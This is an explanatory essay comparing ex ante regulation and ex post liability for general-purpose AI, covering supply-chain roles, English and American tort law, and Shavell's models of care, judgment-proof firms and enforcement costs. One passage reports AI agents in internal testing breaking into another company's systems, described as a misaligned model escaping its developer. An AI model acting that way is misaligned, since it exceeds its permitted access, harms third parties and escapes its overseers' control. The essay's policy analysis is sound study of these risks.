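# Governing AI at the Point of Development or the Point of Use

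## The two choices: when the law acts and whom it binds

A general-purpose AI model is one that people can use for many tasks and build into many products. The same model, such as one behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, may write software for one customer, summarise medical notes for another and help a third plan a fraud. A few companies build these models, and a very large number of firms and people use them. Lawmakers who want to limit the harm can write rules for the builders or for the users. They can also set requirements in advance, or leave the courts to make someone pay after harm occurs. Economists and lawyers developed most of the theory behind these choices for older risks, such as traffic, pollution and defective goods.

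### One model, from training to patient

Suppose a hospital's AI system reads a scan and misses a tumour. Several organisations had a hand in that system.

The *developer* is the company that trained the underlying general-purpose model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. (A *frontier developer* builds the most capable models.) The developer collects a huge body of text, much of it from the internet, and obtains computing power, usually from a cloud company. It then runs a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts text well. Further training improves the model's reasoning and makes it more likely to refuse dangerous requests. No programmer chooses the individual parameters. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) contrasts this with traditional software, where people consciously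 make the design choices, and describes a modern model as largely opaque to human understanding. *Global AI Governance* (Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer) conservatively estimates that developing a model as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, costs around $100 million.

The developer then decides how to release the model. Under closed release, customers send requests through a website or a programming interface, while the developer keeps the weights and can watch for misuse, correct the model and cut a customer off. An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. This lets outside researchers study the model's inner workings directly. But Ramakrishnan stresses that open release is irreversible. A person with modest technical skill can remove the safeguards with further training, and the developer can no longer monitor or correct the copies.

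In the hospital's case, a medical software firm took the model and trained it further on radiology reports. That makes the firm a *downstream developer*, which *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) defines as any actor that fine-tunes or otherwise modifies a model that someone else developed. Fine-tuning means extra training, typically on a much smaller dataset. Other modifications include scaffolding, which is software around the model that lets it, for example, work through a task as an autonomous agent. Downstream developers range from individuals to the makers of Meditron, a medical adaptation of Meta's Llama, and of Agentforce, a business product from Salesforce. Modifying a model usually costs less than 1% as much as the original training, according to research cited in the paper, and the number of downstream developers has grown fast. Microsoft's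 service for building on OpenAI's models had a little over 1,000 client organisations in early 2023 and more than 18,000 by late that year.

The hospital is the *deployer*, an organisation that puts an AI system to work for a particular purpose. A bank that scores loan applications with AI is also a deployer. The radiologist who uses the system is the end user. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) has a separate term for people in the patient's position, "recipient", meaning someone who experiences what the AI does without having had any part in producing it.

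Terms differ between texts. The EU's AI Act calls the developer a "provider" and uses "deployer" for an organisation like the hospital. Reed and colleagues, and Hacker and colleagues, both use "deployer" for the firm in the middle that adapts the model.

The parties also overlap. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to trace links between about 9,700 organisations, and describes the result as a network rather than a chain. OpenAI appears in it as a research lab, a supplier of models and the deployer of its own chatbot. Sometimes the developer is the only party in the chain. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that the company was testing internally, with no customer involved, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Ramakrishnan counts this as the first known case of a misaligned model escaping from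 a frontier company and doing mischief outside.

### Timing and target

The first choice is when the law acts. *Regulation*, or ex ante control, consists of requirements that a party must meet whether or not harm occurs, such as tests, standards, licences and disclosure. *Liability*, or ex post control, is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. Liability can still change behaviour beforehand, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them.

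The second choice is whether the law places the duty on the company that develops the model or on those who use it.

A person can hold any combination of views on when the law should act and whom it should bind, though people tend to conflate the two choices in public debate. "Regulate AI" usually brings to mind tests and licences for the big laboratories, and "existing law is enough" brings to mind lawsuits against whoever misused the technology. Ramakrishnan, however, defends negligence suits against developers and also wants government institutions or neutral experts to oversee developers in advance. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) recommends regulating mainly particular uses and their consequences, with rules that still apply in advance but mostly not to the model itself.

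| | Duty on the developer | Duty on the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| **Regulation (before harm)** | A company must test a new model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. | A hospital must check a diagnostic system on its own patients' records before doctors rely on it. |
| **Liability (after harm)** | Parents sue the company behind a chatbot after their child's suicide. | A patient sues the hospital for malpractice after the system misses a tumour. |

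All four types already exist. The EU requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, as Williams and colleagues note. Ramakrishnan lists more than a dozen recent American suits against AI companies. In one, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida refused in 2025 to dismiss the claim, and Bloomberg Law reported a settlement in January 2026. For deployers, Wang and colleagues point out that regulators applied sector-specific rules to AI in employment, credit, housing and public benefits for years before ChatGPT. Suits for malpractice and discrimination are older than AI, and a lender that turns down borrowers because of their race faces the same kind of claim whether a clerk or a computer made the decision.

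A country can use all four at once. The table leaves out an important party, the downstream developer. The medical software firm is a user to OpenAI or Meta but a maker to the hospital. Hacker and colleagues call the line between developing and deploying a billion-dollar question, since a firm's obligations and exposure to lawsuits depend on which side it falls on.

### The vocabulary of accident law

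The case for any of these duties begins with *externality*, a cost that an activity imposes on others and the party responsible does not pay. A factory that pollutes a river saves money on filters while the town downstream pays to clean its water. In *Liability for Accidents*, the law-and-economics scholar Steven Shavell (2008) distinguishes such strangers from a firm's customers. Customers who know that a product is risky will pay less for it, so the seller bears some of the cost of that risk. A pedestrian has no such influence over a passing driver, and a person whose savings a fraudster steals with a model's help has none over the firm that provides the model.

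*Care* is any burden a party takes on to make harm less likely, as when a driver slows down near a school or a developer holds back a release for another month of testing. It is distinct from the *level of activity*, which is how often, or on what scale, a party does the risky thing. A driver who is careful on every trip still puts more people at risk by driving twice as far. Similarly, a hospital might run its diagnostic system on every scan or only on a few, with equal care each time. "Shavell's model of regulation and liability" depends on this distinction because courts find it much easier to judge whether someone was careful than whether they should have done less of the activity.

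Under *negligence*, a party is liable only if it took less care than the law requires. A hospital would probably be negligent if it kept using its system after radiologists had reported missed tumours. The law firm Burges Salmon explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that, in English law, the defendant must have owed a duty of care, fallen below the required standard, and thereby caused foreseeable harm. The victim needs no contract with the defendant. An article in the legal publication Lawfare explains that under American law a company owes this duty to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk, so frontier developers already face a considerable risk of liability if their carelessness causes injury or property damage.

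*Strict liability* makes a party pay for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* gives the example of a neighbour's dog that slips through a fence and damages a car. The neighbour pays, no matter how good the fence was. Shavell notes that courts reserve this rule mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives, and that negligence is the dominant rule elsewhere.

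*Product liability* covers injury and property damage from defective products. If a kettle's faulty switch starts a kitchen fire, the owner can claim against the manufacturer. Brookings' *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms* also includes harm from misrepresentations about products. The doctrine combines strict liability with fault-based liability. Whether it applies to AI models is unsettled in the United States. According to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. Ordinary negligence is therefore the only kind of accident liability that clearly applies to American developers today.

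### Why general-purpose AI fits older law badly

Accident law usually assumes that somebody understood the risk and could have done something about it. This was often true of older AI systems built for a single task. Wang and colleagues describe such systems, including ones for screening tenants, where the developer and deployer often worked together and could both foresee the likely harms. But the developer of a general-purpose model does not know whether a given customer will use it for bedtime stories, legal drafting or hiring. Foreseeability limits liability in most areas of law. Telephone makers, for example, are not liable for crimes that people plan over the phone, and courts have been reluctant to blame the makers of other general tools with many lawful uses.

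English lawyers have recently applied this reasoning to AI. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement of July 2026, covers unintended harms. In Burges Salmon's summary, a careless user is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, and so is the developer of a narrowly targeted application. The developer of a general-purpose model is in most circumstances unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the Taskforce reasons that such a model has so many possible uses that a claimant may struggle to show that the developer could have foreseen the one that caused the harm.

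How much this protects developers depends on the harm. A developer can hardly foresee how a particular hospital will configure a diagnostic system, but developers do test whether their models can help with biological weapons. According to Ramakrishnan, OpenAI announced in June 2026 that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. A developer that has published such a finding would have trouble arguing that the danger was unforeseeable.

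The deployer has the opposite problem. The hospital knows what it uses the system for, but it cannot look inside the model, and with a closed model neither can the medical software firm. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) considers a downstream developer that must explain each of its system's predictions. The firm cannot probe the original model as it could one built in-house, so it has to piece together an explanation from those its suppliers provide, and the result can become less reliable at each step. Reed and colleagues add that suppliers may keep what they know about risks confidential, or may not know they have created one. Some risks arise only when components are combined. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data unintentionally weakened a model's safety training. A medical firm could do this to its own product, and both it and the original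 developer might not notice.

AI agents make prediction even harder. The deployer sets the goal and the agent chooses the steps, so a bank that knows its purpose may not know what the agent will do to achieve it.

Older law has rules for products that several firms made together. Under the American component-parts doctrine, the supplier of a part is generally liable only if the part was itself defective or the supplier played a substantial role in building it into the larger product. That works for a bolt in a crane, which an engineer can take out and examine. Wang and colleagues argue that it works poorly for a fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning changes the component itself, and nobody can cleanly separate the original from the later changes. Courts would have to work out, at considerable expense, who changed what and how each change contributed to the harm. Wang and colleagues think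 courts could still use ordinary product liability, holding every seller in the chain liable and letting the sellers divide the liability among themselves. They see no reason to exempt the original developers, given how much control those developers keep over their systems.

Anyone choosing among the four cells of the table, or combining them, therefore has to answer several questions:

- When does the prospect of paying damages make a company as careful as a rule would?
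- What becomes of that incentive when the harm exceeds everything the company owns, or when it is spread so thinly that no victim finds a lawsuit worthwhile?
- Who knows most about how dangerous a model is: its developer, its deployer or a regulator?
- Could insurance, strict liability or larger damages make lawsuits an effective check on catastrophic risk?
- Which party along the supply chain can prevent a given harm most cheaply?
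- Does the risk of catastrophe justify rules on developers even where rules on uses handle ordinary harms better?
- How do the laws in force in late 2026 divide these duties, and does the evidence support the way they do it?

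## Shavell's model of regulation and liability

The prospect of paying damages can make a company as careful as the best rule would, but only under certain conditions. Economists' standard account of those conditions comes from two papers that Shavell circulated in 1983 and published in 1984. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* lists four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay for the harm, whether victims will sue, and what each system costs to run. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* models the first three mathematically.

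### The four determinants

Under regulation, an authority decides how much precaution a risk deserves, while liability leaves that decision to the party that creates the risk, which takes into account the damages it might have to pay. Liability therefore works better where that party knows more than the authority. In Shavell's example, someone chops down a tree in their back garden, and no authority could know much about the chance that this particular tree will land on the neighbour's garage. An authority does better where the danger is obvious to everybody, as with speeding past a school, or where judging it takes expert medical or ecological knowledge.

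The owner of the tree can probably pay for the garage. But the loss from a hotel fire, dam collapse or nuclear accident can exceed everything the responsible firm owns. A firm with $10 million in assets loses the same $10 million whether it causes $10 million of harm or $10 billion, so liability gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger harm.

The neighbour also knows who damaged the garage and will sue if necessary. Suing is harder for many victims of pollution or disease. A case of lung cancer may come from workplace exposure, medical X-rays or natural causes. Some harm appears only after many years, and some spreads over so many people that no single victim gains by suing. A firm that expects to escape lawsuits has less reason to prevent the harm.

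Courts and lawyers cost money only after someone has been harmed, while a regulator has to spend money checking every firm, including the careful ones.

### Ideal care

In the model, each party engages in a risky activity and chooses an amount x to spend on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, but each additional dollar reduces it by less than the one before. An accident causes h dollars of harm. This harm varies across parties, from a minimum of a to a maximum of b, and each party knows its own h. Everyone is risk-neutral, which means they regard a 1% chance of losing $100 as equivalent to losing $1 for certain.

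Society does best when the total of spending on care and expected harm is as low as possible, so each party should choose the x that minimises

x + p(x)h.

The party should keep spending on care until one more dollar prevents only one dollar of expected harm. In symbols, 1 = −p′(x)h, where p′(x) is the change in the probability of harm per extra dollar. The solution, x∗(h), rises with h, so a party that could do more harm should take more care.

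In Shavell's numerical example, a party that spends x dollars on care has an accident with probability p(x) = e^(−0.1x). With no care an accident is certain, and every further $10 of care divides its probability by about 2.7. The harm from an accident, h, is equally likely to be any multiple of $1,000 from $10,000 to $100,000. The ideal level of care is x∗(h) = 10 ln(0.1h), so the least dangerous party should spend $69.08 and the most dangerous $92.10. At that level of care, every party's expected harm is $10.

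### Liability alone and regulation alone

Suppose first that the only law is strict liability. Victims sue with probability q, and the party owns assets worth y. If it causes an accident and someone sues, it pays min(h, y), the smaller of the harm and its assets. It therefore minimises

x + p(x)·q·min(h, y).

This is society's problem with q·min(h, y) in place of h, so liability induces the party to spend L(h) = x∗(q·min(h, y)) on care. L(h) is ideal if a lawsuit is certain and the party can pay in full (q = 1 and y ≥ h), and too low otherwise. For example, a party that could do $100,000 of harm, owns $60,000 and expects a lawsuit half the time behaves as if the harm were $30,000. It spends $80.06 on care instead of $92.10, which makes an accident more than three times as likely. Even weakened liability has the advantage that more dangerous parties take more care than less dangerous ones,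 as long as the harm they could do doesn't exceed their assets.

Regulation has the opposite strengths. A regulator can demand care from a party however little it owns and however unlikely a lawsuit is. But in the model the regulator knows only the spread of harm across all parties and cannot tell which party is which, so it has to set one standard, s, for everybody. It minimises

s + p(s)E(h),

where E(h) is the average harm. The best standard is s∗ = x∗(E(h)), the ideal care for a party of average danger. In the example the average harm is $55,000 and the standard is 10 ln(5,500) = $86.12. The least dangerous party has to overspend by about $17, and the most dangerous gets away with underspending by about $6. A regulator that could see each party's h would simply order x∗(h), and there would be no need for liability.

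To compare the two systems, take the average over all parties of care plus expected harm. Regulation wins when

s∗ + p(s∗)E(h) < E[L(h) + p(L(h))h].

Regulation does better than liability when q or y is low enough. If nobody ever sues, or parties own nothing, liability produces no care. Regulation also does better when liability is even slightly weakened and harms cluster closely enough around the average, because a single standard then fits nearly every party. Liability does better when lawsuits are likely, assets are ample and parties differ a lot. If q = 1 and y ≥ b, liability leads every party to take the ideal level of care, which no uniform standard can do while parties differ.

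Shavell works through three combinations of assets and probability of suit. The table shows the average total cost per party in each. If everyone took ideal care, this average would be $94.62.

| Assets, chance of suit | Cost with liability alone | Cost with $86.12 standard alone | Best standard alongside liability | Cost with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000, 90% | $94.73 | $96.12 | $70 | $94.73 |
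| $70,000, 65% | $96.17 | $96.12 | $76 | $96.04 |
| $60,000, 50% | $99.44 | $96.12 | $86.12 | $96.12 |

Liability's average cost is clearly lower than the standard's in the top row and higher in the bottom row. Shavell reports that it is also lower in the middle row, but by the model's formulas the standard's cost is lower there by five cents. All these differences are tiny compared with the average cost of $55,000 if there were no law, when parties would take no care and every one would have an accident.

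### Why joint use can be best

Shavell's main conclusion is that liability and regulation often work better together. When both apply, each party must meet the standard and is liable for any harm, so it spends the larger of s and L(h) on care.

Under regulation alone, lowering the standard slightly from s∗ would lead every party to take less care, including the most dangerous. If reasonably strong liability is also in force, the dangerous parties don't change their level of care, because the threat of damages already makes them take more than s∗ requires. Only the less dangerous parties cut back, and many of them were taking more care than their risk justified. The regulator can therefore set a lower standard than it would need without liability.

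The best joint standard, s∗∗, fits the parties that liability leaves behind. It satisfies

1 = −p′(s)·E(h | h < h(s)),

where h(s) is the harm at which liability alone would bring a party up to s, and the last term is the average harm among parties below that point. That average is lower than E(h), so s∗∗ is lower than s∗. It is still higher than x∗(a), the ideal care for the least dangerous party.

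In the top row of the table, the standard falls from $86.12 to $70 and affects only parties that would do less than about $13,000 of harm. In the middle row, it falls to $76 and affects those below about $31,000. In the bottom row, liability is so weak that even the most dangerous party would spend only $80.06 without a standard. If the regulator lowered the standard, every party would spend less than $86.12, so the standard stays there and liability adds nothing.

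The general result is that liability alone is best if it works perfectly, regulation alone is enough if liability is very weak, and joint use is best in between. But the gain from joint use can be very small. In the top row, adding a standard to liability saves about a tenth of a cent per party, so a regulator that cost one cent per party would wipe out the gain. In the middle row, joint use saves eight cents compared with the standard alone. Other numbers would give larger or smaller gains, and the model does not show which are realistic for any actual industry.

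Shavell finds some support for the model in existing law. Many risky activities are subject to both regulation and liability, and a firm that meets a regulation can generally still be liable. Regulatory requirements therefore act as minimums, much as in the model. Shavell warns against treating this as strong evidence, since interest groups also influence what lawmakers choose.

### When the regulator knows something the parties do not

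So far, Shavell has assumed that each party knows everything about its own risk. He then splits harm into two parts, h = h₁ + h₂. Each party knows its own h₁, but only the regulator knows h₂, which is the same for all parties. For example, a health agency might understand a chemical's toxicity better than the many factories that use it. Shavell assumes that the regulator cannot simply tell the parties what it knows, because the information may be too complex or technical.

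Under liability alone, the parties have to act on their estimate of h₂. If h₂ is higher than they think, they take too little care even when they expect to pay in full, and any weakness in liability makes the shortfall bigger. If h₂ is lower than they think, their overestimate raises the care they take, while any weakness in liability reduces it. Under regulation alone, the regulator can base its standard on the true h₂, s∗(h₂) = x∗(E(h₁) + h₂), but it still cannot tailor the standard to each party's h₁.

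In the numerical version h₁ is equally likely to be any thousand-dollar amount from $0 to $90,000, and h₂ is $0, $10,000 or $20,000 with equal probability. Parties have assets of $80,000 and face a 90% chance of suit. The best standards without liability are:

- $84.12 if h₂ is $0;
- $86.12 if h₂ is $10,000;
- $87.80 if h₂ is $20,000.

Liability alone still does better than each of these. The regulator's extra knowledge is worth less here than the parties' knowledge of their own circumstances, but it changes the best joint policy. When h₂ is $10,000, as the parties expect on average, the best joint standard is $70 and affects about 3% of them. When h₂ is $20,000, the standard rises to $81 and affects about 30%. When h₂ is $0, the parties already take more than enough care, and the regulator should set no standard.

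Shavell shows that if the hidden danger is large enough, regulation alone does as well as regulation combined with liability, because parties that badly underestimate a risk do not respond much to the threat of paying for the harm. This argument supports an AI regulator only if the regulator knows something about the danger that developers do not.

### Why running costs favour liability

The model leaves out the cost of running each system. *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell 2012) isolates this cost by assuming that courts and regulators are equally accurate and spend the same amount to check one party's precautions.

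In the example, a restaurant could install sprinklers for $2,000, which would cut its long-run risk of a fire from 4% to 1%. A fire would do $100,000 of harm, so the sprinklers prevent $3,000 of expected harm and are worth installing. Checking whether a restaurant has them costs $500, which a regulator would have to spend on every restaurant it inspects. Under negligence, a court checks for sprinklers only after a fire. Restaurants install them because going without would mean a 4% chance of paying $100,000, or $4,000 on average. Since fires then happen 1% of the time, the expected cost of checking is 1% of $500, or $5 per restaurant.

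Random inspections lower the cost of regulation, but it still exceeds the cost of negligence. If the fine is also $100,000, the regulator has to inspect 2% of restaurants to make the expected fine match the $2,000 price of sprinklers. That costs $10 per restaurant, twice as much as negligence. Inspecting only 1% would fail, because the expected fine would be $1,000 and restaurants would save money by breaking the rule. Checking 1% is enough under negligence because a restaurant without sprinklers raises its own chance of ending up in court to 4%, whereas the chance of a random inspection is the same for every restaurant.

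Shavell made a rougher version of this calculation for the 1983 model. If nine disputes in ten settle at a cost of about $100 and the tenth goes to trial at a cost of $1,000, each accident costs the legal system roughly $200 on average. The average chance of an accident under liability in the model is about 0.0003, so the expected cost is six cents per party. (The paper gives 18 cents because of a multiplication error.) Regulation would be cheaper only if checking compliance cost less than that, which only occasional spot checks could plausibly achieve.

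Because courts examine so few cases, they can examine each one thoroughly. After a restaurant fire, for example, a court may consider many things that no fire code covers. Shavell thinks that meeting a regulation should not protect a firm from a negligence claim, because the regulator will not have checked everything that matters.

Liability's cost advantage over regulation has limits. A fire can destroy evidence of whether the restaurant had sprinklers. Some rules are very cheap to enforce; as Shavell points out in *Liability for Accidents*, anyone can see whether a factory's smokestack is tall enough. When pollution harms millions of people continuously, measuring each victim's damages in court would probably cost more than regulating the factory. The sprinkler calculation also assumes that the restaurant can pay the $100,000. If its assets are worth far less than the harm, regulation may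 be the better choice even though it costs more to enforce.

### Negligence, uncertain courts and unequal wealth

The 1983 model uses strict liability, although negligence is the more common rule. Shavell says in a footnote that negligence would leave the character of the results essentially unchanged. But it can change the particular results substantially, because a party that takes the required care under negligence pays no damages. Spending the last few dollars needed to reach that level of care removes all of the party's liability, which can be enough to motivate even a party that could not pay for all the harm.

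If courts in the numerical example require x∗(h) from each party, a party will comply as long as q·min(h, y) is at least h/e, or about 37% of the harm. Every party meets this condition when assets are $80,000 and the chance of suit is 90%, and also when they are $70,000 and 65%. In both cases, liability alone would produce ideal care, and a regulatory standard would not improve on it. Even with $60,000 and 50%, all parties that would do less than about $81,500 of harm would take ideal care.

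One disadvantage of negligence is that a party that has taken due care does not pay for the harm that still occurs, which in the example averages $10 each time it engages in the activity. It therefore has too little reason to do less of the activity. Regulation usually has the same problem, because a rule may require a factory to install scrubbers without limiting how much it produces. Strict liability makes injurers take the remaining harm into account, provided they can pay for it.

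The other disadvantage is that courts need to know what ideal care is, and parties need to be able to predict what courts will say. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, a working paper that became a 1990 article in the *American Economic Review*, asked what happens when they cannot. Their firm can always pay and victims always sue, but the firm has to choose its care before it learns what standard a court will apply. It minimises

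C(x) + A(x)R(x),

where C(x) is the cost of care, A(x) the expected cost of accidents and R(x) the probability that a court would find x inadequate. Extra care now helps the firm in two ways, by making accidents less likely and by making a finding of negligence less likely.

Suppose the firm is already at the ideal level x∗. The effect on its costs of one more dollar of care is

C′(x∗)[1 − R(x∗)] − A(x∗)g(x∗),

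where g(x∗) measures how likely it is that the court's standard lies very close to x∗. If the firm is nearly sure of the standard, g(x∗) is large and the expression is negative. A few extra dollars then buy near-complete protection from liability, so the firm takes more care than is ideal. If the court's standard could lie almost anywhere, g(x∗) is small and the expression is positive. The firm has a fair chance of escaping liability whatever it does at the margin, so it takes too little care.

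Shavell gives the example of a party that would do $55,000 of harm and whose ideal spending on care is $86.12. If the party's beliefs about the court's standard follow a bell curve centred on $86.12, it spends too much on care when the standard deviation is below about $8 and too little when it is above.

Kolstad and colleagues gave car accidents as an example of low uncertainty and genetic engineering, which was then new, as an example of high uncertainty. Frontier AI looks more like genetic engineering, since American courts have hardly begun to say how much care a developer owes.

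A regulatory minimum can help in such cases. In the model, the firm learns from the minimum that no court will accept less than s, so it raises its estimate of what a court will demand and takes more care. The best minimum is again below the ideal level of care, because liability leads the firm to make up the difference. But if the firm was already spending too much on care, the minimum makes matters worse. Uncertainty about the courts is therefore an argument for regulation only where that uncertainty leads to too little care.

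This argument has gaps. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Ewerhart and Schmitz, 1998), a comment on the article, showed that the formula for the firm's costs needs extra assumptions. It holds, for example, if courts award average instead of actual damages and the probability of an accident does not depend on whatever makes the court's standard uncertain. *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Schmitz, 2000) raised the more basic problem that the model gives no reason to have liability at all, since the regulator could set the standard at x∗ and get ideal care without the courts.

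Schmitz also questioned Shavell's case for joint use. In Shavell's model, a party that victims sue only 65% of the time pays damages equal to the harm, so it pays too little on average. A court could correct for this by dividing damages by q, the probability of suit. A party that did $10,000 of harm would then owe about $15,400. With that correction, every party whose harm is no more than q·y, where y is its assets, takes ideal care under liability alone. Adding a low regulatory standard would only make some of these parties overspend. A standard high enough to affect the most dangerous parties would bind everyone, and liability would then have no effect. So if all parties have the same assets, whichever of liability or regulation works better alone is always at least as good as the combination. In the middle row of Shavell's table, the correction would lower the cost of liability alone to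 about $95.56, below the $96.04 for joint use.

Schmitz found that differences in injurers' wealth can also justify using regulation and liability together, even if courts don't make persistent errors. Liability deters injurers that can pay damages, and the regulatory standard controls those that can't. If enough injurers are poor, using both works better than using either alone, and the best standard is again lower than under regulation alone. This fits AI fairly well, since a start-up may be fine-tuning a model made by one of the richest companies in the world.

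*The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* gives another reason why the best policy may combine the two, which applies to risks that victims can partly avoid. For these risks, negligence liability alone is inefficient when compensation is incomplete, as it is after a death or serious injury.

Even Schmitz's result depends on the regulator having to treat rich and poor injurers alike. If it could set standards according to wealth, it would do best to regulate only poor injurers and leave rich ones to liability. Schmitz doubts that this would be acceptable, since exempting the rich might violate equal protection under the law.

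## Harms too large to pay for or too diffuse to sue over

Liability gives a company too little reason to take care if the company could not pay for the harm or if nobody would sue. With AI, the worst disasters people fear would cost more than any developer owns, and many everyday losses are too small or too hard to trace for a lawsuit.

### The judgment-proof problem

A party is *judgment-proof* when it cannot pay in full the damages that a court could order. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that such a party takes too little care and engages in risky activities it should avoid, because it treats any loss above its assets as equal to its assets. Shavell's example is an electricity company with assets of $100 million that plans a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage. The company may spend too little on safety, and it may build the plant even if it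 isn't worth the risk, because most of the possible loss would fall on other people.

Such a company has little reason to insure itself. If an injurer with $30,000 in assets bought full coverage against a possible $100,000 harm, 70% of the premium would pay for losses it would not otherwise bear. In Shavell's model, a risk-neutral injurer that cannot pay for the whole harm buys no insurance, which is one argument for making insurance compulsory.

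### How much extra risk a firm tolerates

A simple formula, which generalises Shavell's numerical example, gives a sense of the scale. Let the probability of an accident be

p(x) = e^(−kx),

where x is again spending on care and every 1/k dollars of it divides the probability by about 2.7. In Shavell's example, k was 0.1. At the ideal level of care for a harm of h, k·p(x)·h = 1, so the ideal probability is 1/(kh).

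Under strict liability, a firm with assets y and a chance q of facing a lawsuit acts as if the harm were q·min(h, y), so it stops spending when the probability has fallen to 1/(k·q·min(h, y)). Dividing this by the ideal probability gives

tolerated probability ÷ ideal probability = h / (q·min(h, y)).

If the firm's assets cover a tenth of the harm and it has a 50% chance of facing a lawsuit, it tolerates 1/(0.5 × 0.1) = 20 times the ideal probability of an accident.

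As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer with $100 billion wants to release a model that could cause a $1 trillion disaster. Every $100 million spent on precautions divides the probability of disaster by 2.7, and victims would sue half the time. Ideally, the developer would spend about $921 million, leaving a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster. Liability would lead it to spend only $621 million, leaving a 1 in 500 chance. The developer would save $300 million, while the expected harm would rise from $100 million to $2 billion.

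Liability also distorts the developer's decision about whether to release the model. Care and expected damages cost the developer about $721 million, so it releases the model if it expects to earn more than that. The full cost of the release, including harm that the developer would never pay for, is about $2.6 billion.

The formula assumes that the firm is risk-neutral, knows the odds, has no insurance and cares only about the money it has now. It also assumes that the firm finds some care worthwhile, but a firm with almost nothing to lose takes none. The result depends heavily on how spending on care reduces the probability of an accident. If halving that probability required doubling the spending, the ratio would be the square root of the one above, or about 4.5 instead of 20.

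### Why negligence suffers less, up to a point

A negligence rule can motivate even a firm that could not pay for all the harm to take care, because meeting the required standard frees it from liability. With the exponential formula, the firm meets the standard as long as q·min(h, y) is at least 37% of h, as in Shavell's example. If lawsuits were certain, a developer with $100 billion would take ideal care against disasters causing up to about $270 billion in harm, compared with only $100 billion under strict liability.

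Above that limit, the developer is better off ignoring the standard, and its care drops to what it would have been under strict liability. The trillion-dollar disaster is well above the limit, so negligence law would leave the same twentyfold risk.

Even the advantage for smaller disasters depends on the standard model's simplifying assumption that a careless firm pays for every accident it has. Real courts ask whether the accident would have happened anyway. Ben-Shahar (1997), in *Causation and Forseeability*, illustrates this with a stadium fence that should be 10 feet high but is only 9. The owner is liable for balls that cross between 9 and 10 feet, but not for those that would have cleared a proper fence. A small shortfall in care then creates only a small liability, so liability does not drop sharply when the firm meets the standard. In the exponential example, the firm would choose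 the same care as under strict liability, whatever its assets.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005), in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, find that once courts apply this test, negligence can work better than strict liability, as well as it, or worse, depending on the kind of precaution. With AI, a court would have to decide whether another month of testing would have caught the flaw that caused the harm, which is much harder than measuring a physical precaution such as a fence.

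### What care costs and what it achieves

Shavell's 1986 model treats care as effort, such as a driver's attention, that leaves the injurer's bank balance alone. But a developer pays for testing with money that victims could otherwise claim. In 1990 the economist Randolph Beard showed that this can change the result, as Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, explain. A firm with assets A that spends x on care has only A − x left for victims. If the harm would exceed that, and a lawsuit is certain, the firm minimises

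x + p(x)(A − x).

The firm's best choice of x satisfies −p′(x)(A − x) = 1 − p(x). Another dollar of care costs the firm only 1 − p(x) dollars on average, because with probability p(x) that dollar would have gone to the victims anyway. This discount can lead a firm whose assets nearly cover the harm to take more care than is ideal, while poorer firms still take too little.

This kind of overspending is unlikely to matter for rare disasters. In the exponential case, it happens only when the harm exceeds the firm's remaining assets by less than 1/k, which is $100 million in the trillion-dollar example.

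Miceli and Segerson also include the cost of going to court. Victims have no reason to sue a firm whose remaining assets would not cover both sides' legal costs, so the poorest firms can take no care at all without being sued.

Some precautions make a disaster smaller instead of less likely. A developer might build a way to shut down thousands of agents quickly, or release a model to a few customers first. Suppose such a precaution would cut the damage from $100 billion to $50 billion. If the disaster happened, a firm that could pay in full but expects only a 50% chance of being sued would still save $25 billion in expected liability. A firm with $10 billion in assets would save nothing, because it would lose everything either way.

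Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show that a low chance of being sued and limited assets have the same effect only in the standard model, where care lowers the probability of an accident and does not use up assets that victims could claim. They point out that lawmakers sometimes cap liability themselves. The American Oil Pollution Act of 1990, for instance, limited an onshore facility's liability to $350 million.

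### Evidence from hazardous industries

Economists have looked for these effects in industries where injuries may surface decades later and cost more than a small firm owns. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins tested whether companies avoid liability by leaving dangerous work to small firms. They compared changes in the number of small corporations across American industries between 1967 and 1980, using workers' exposure to carcinogens to measure danger. They estimated that the wish to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations by about 20%. But hazardous industries differ from others in many ways, so the comparison cannot fully rule out other reasons for the growth.

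*Accidents Waiting to Happen* (2002), by the economists Anna Alberini and David Austin, compares toxic spills in American states that held polluters strictly liable for cleaning up hazardous waste with spills in states that did not. They found signs that small firms took on riskier production where liability was strict. If so, strict liability partly moved the danger to firms that it could not deter.

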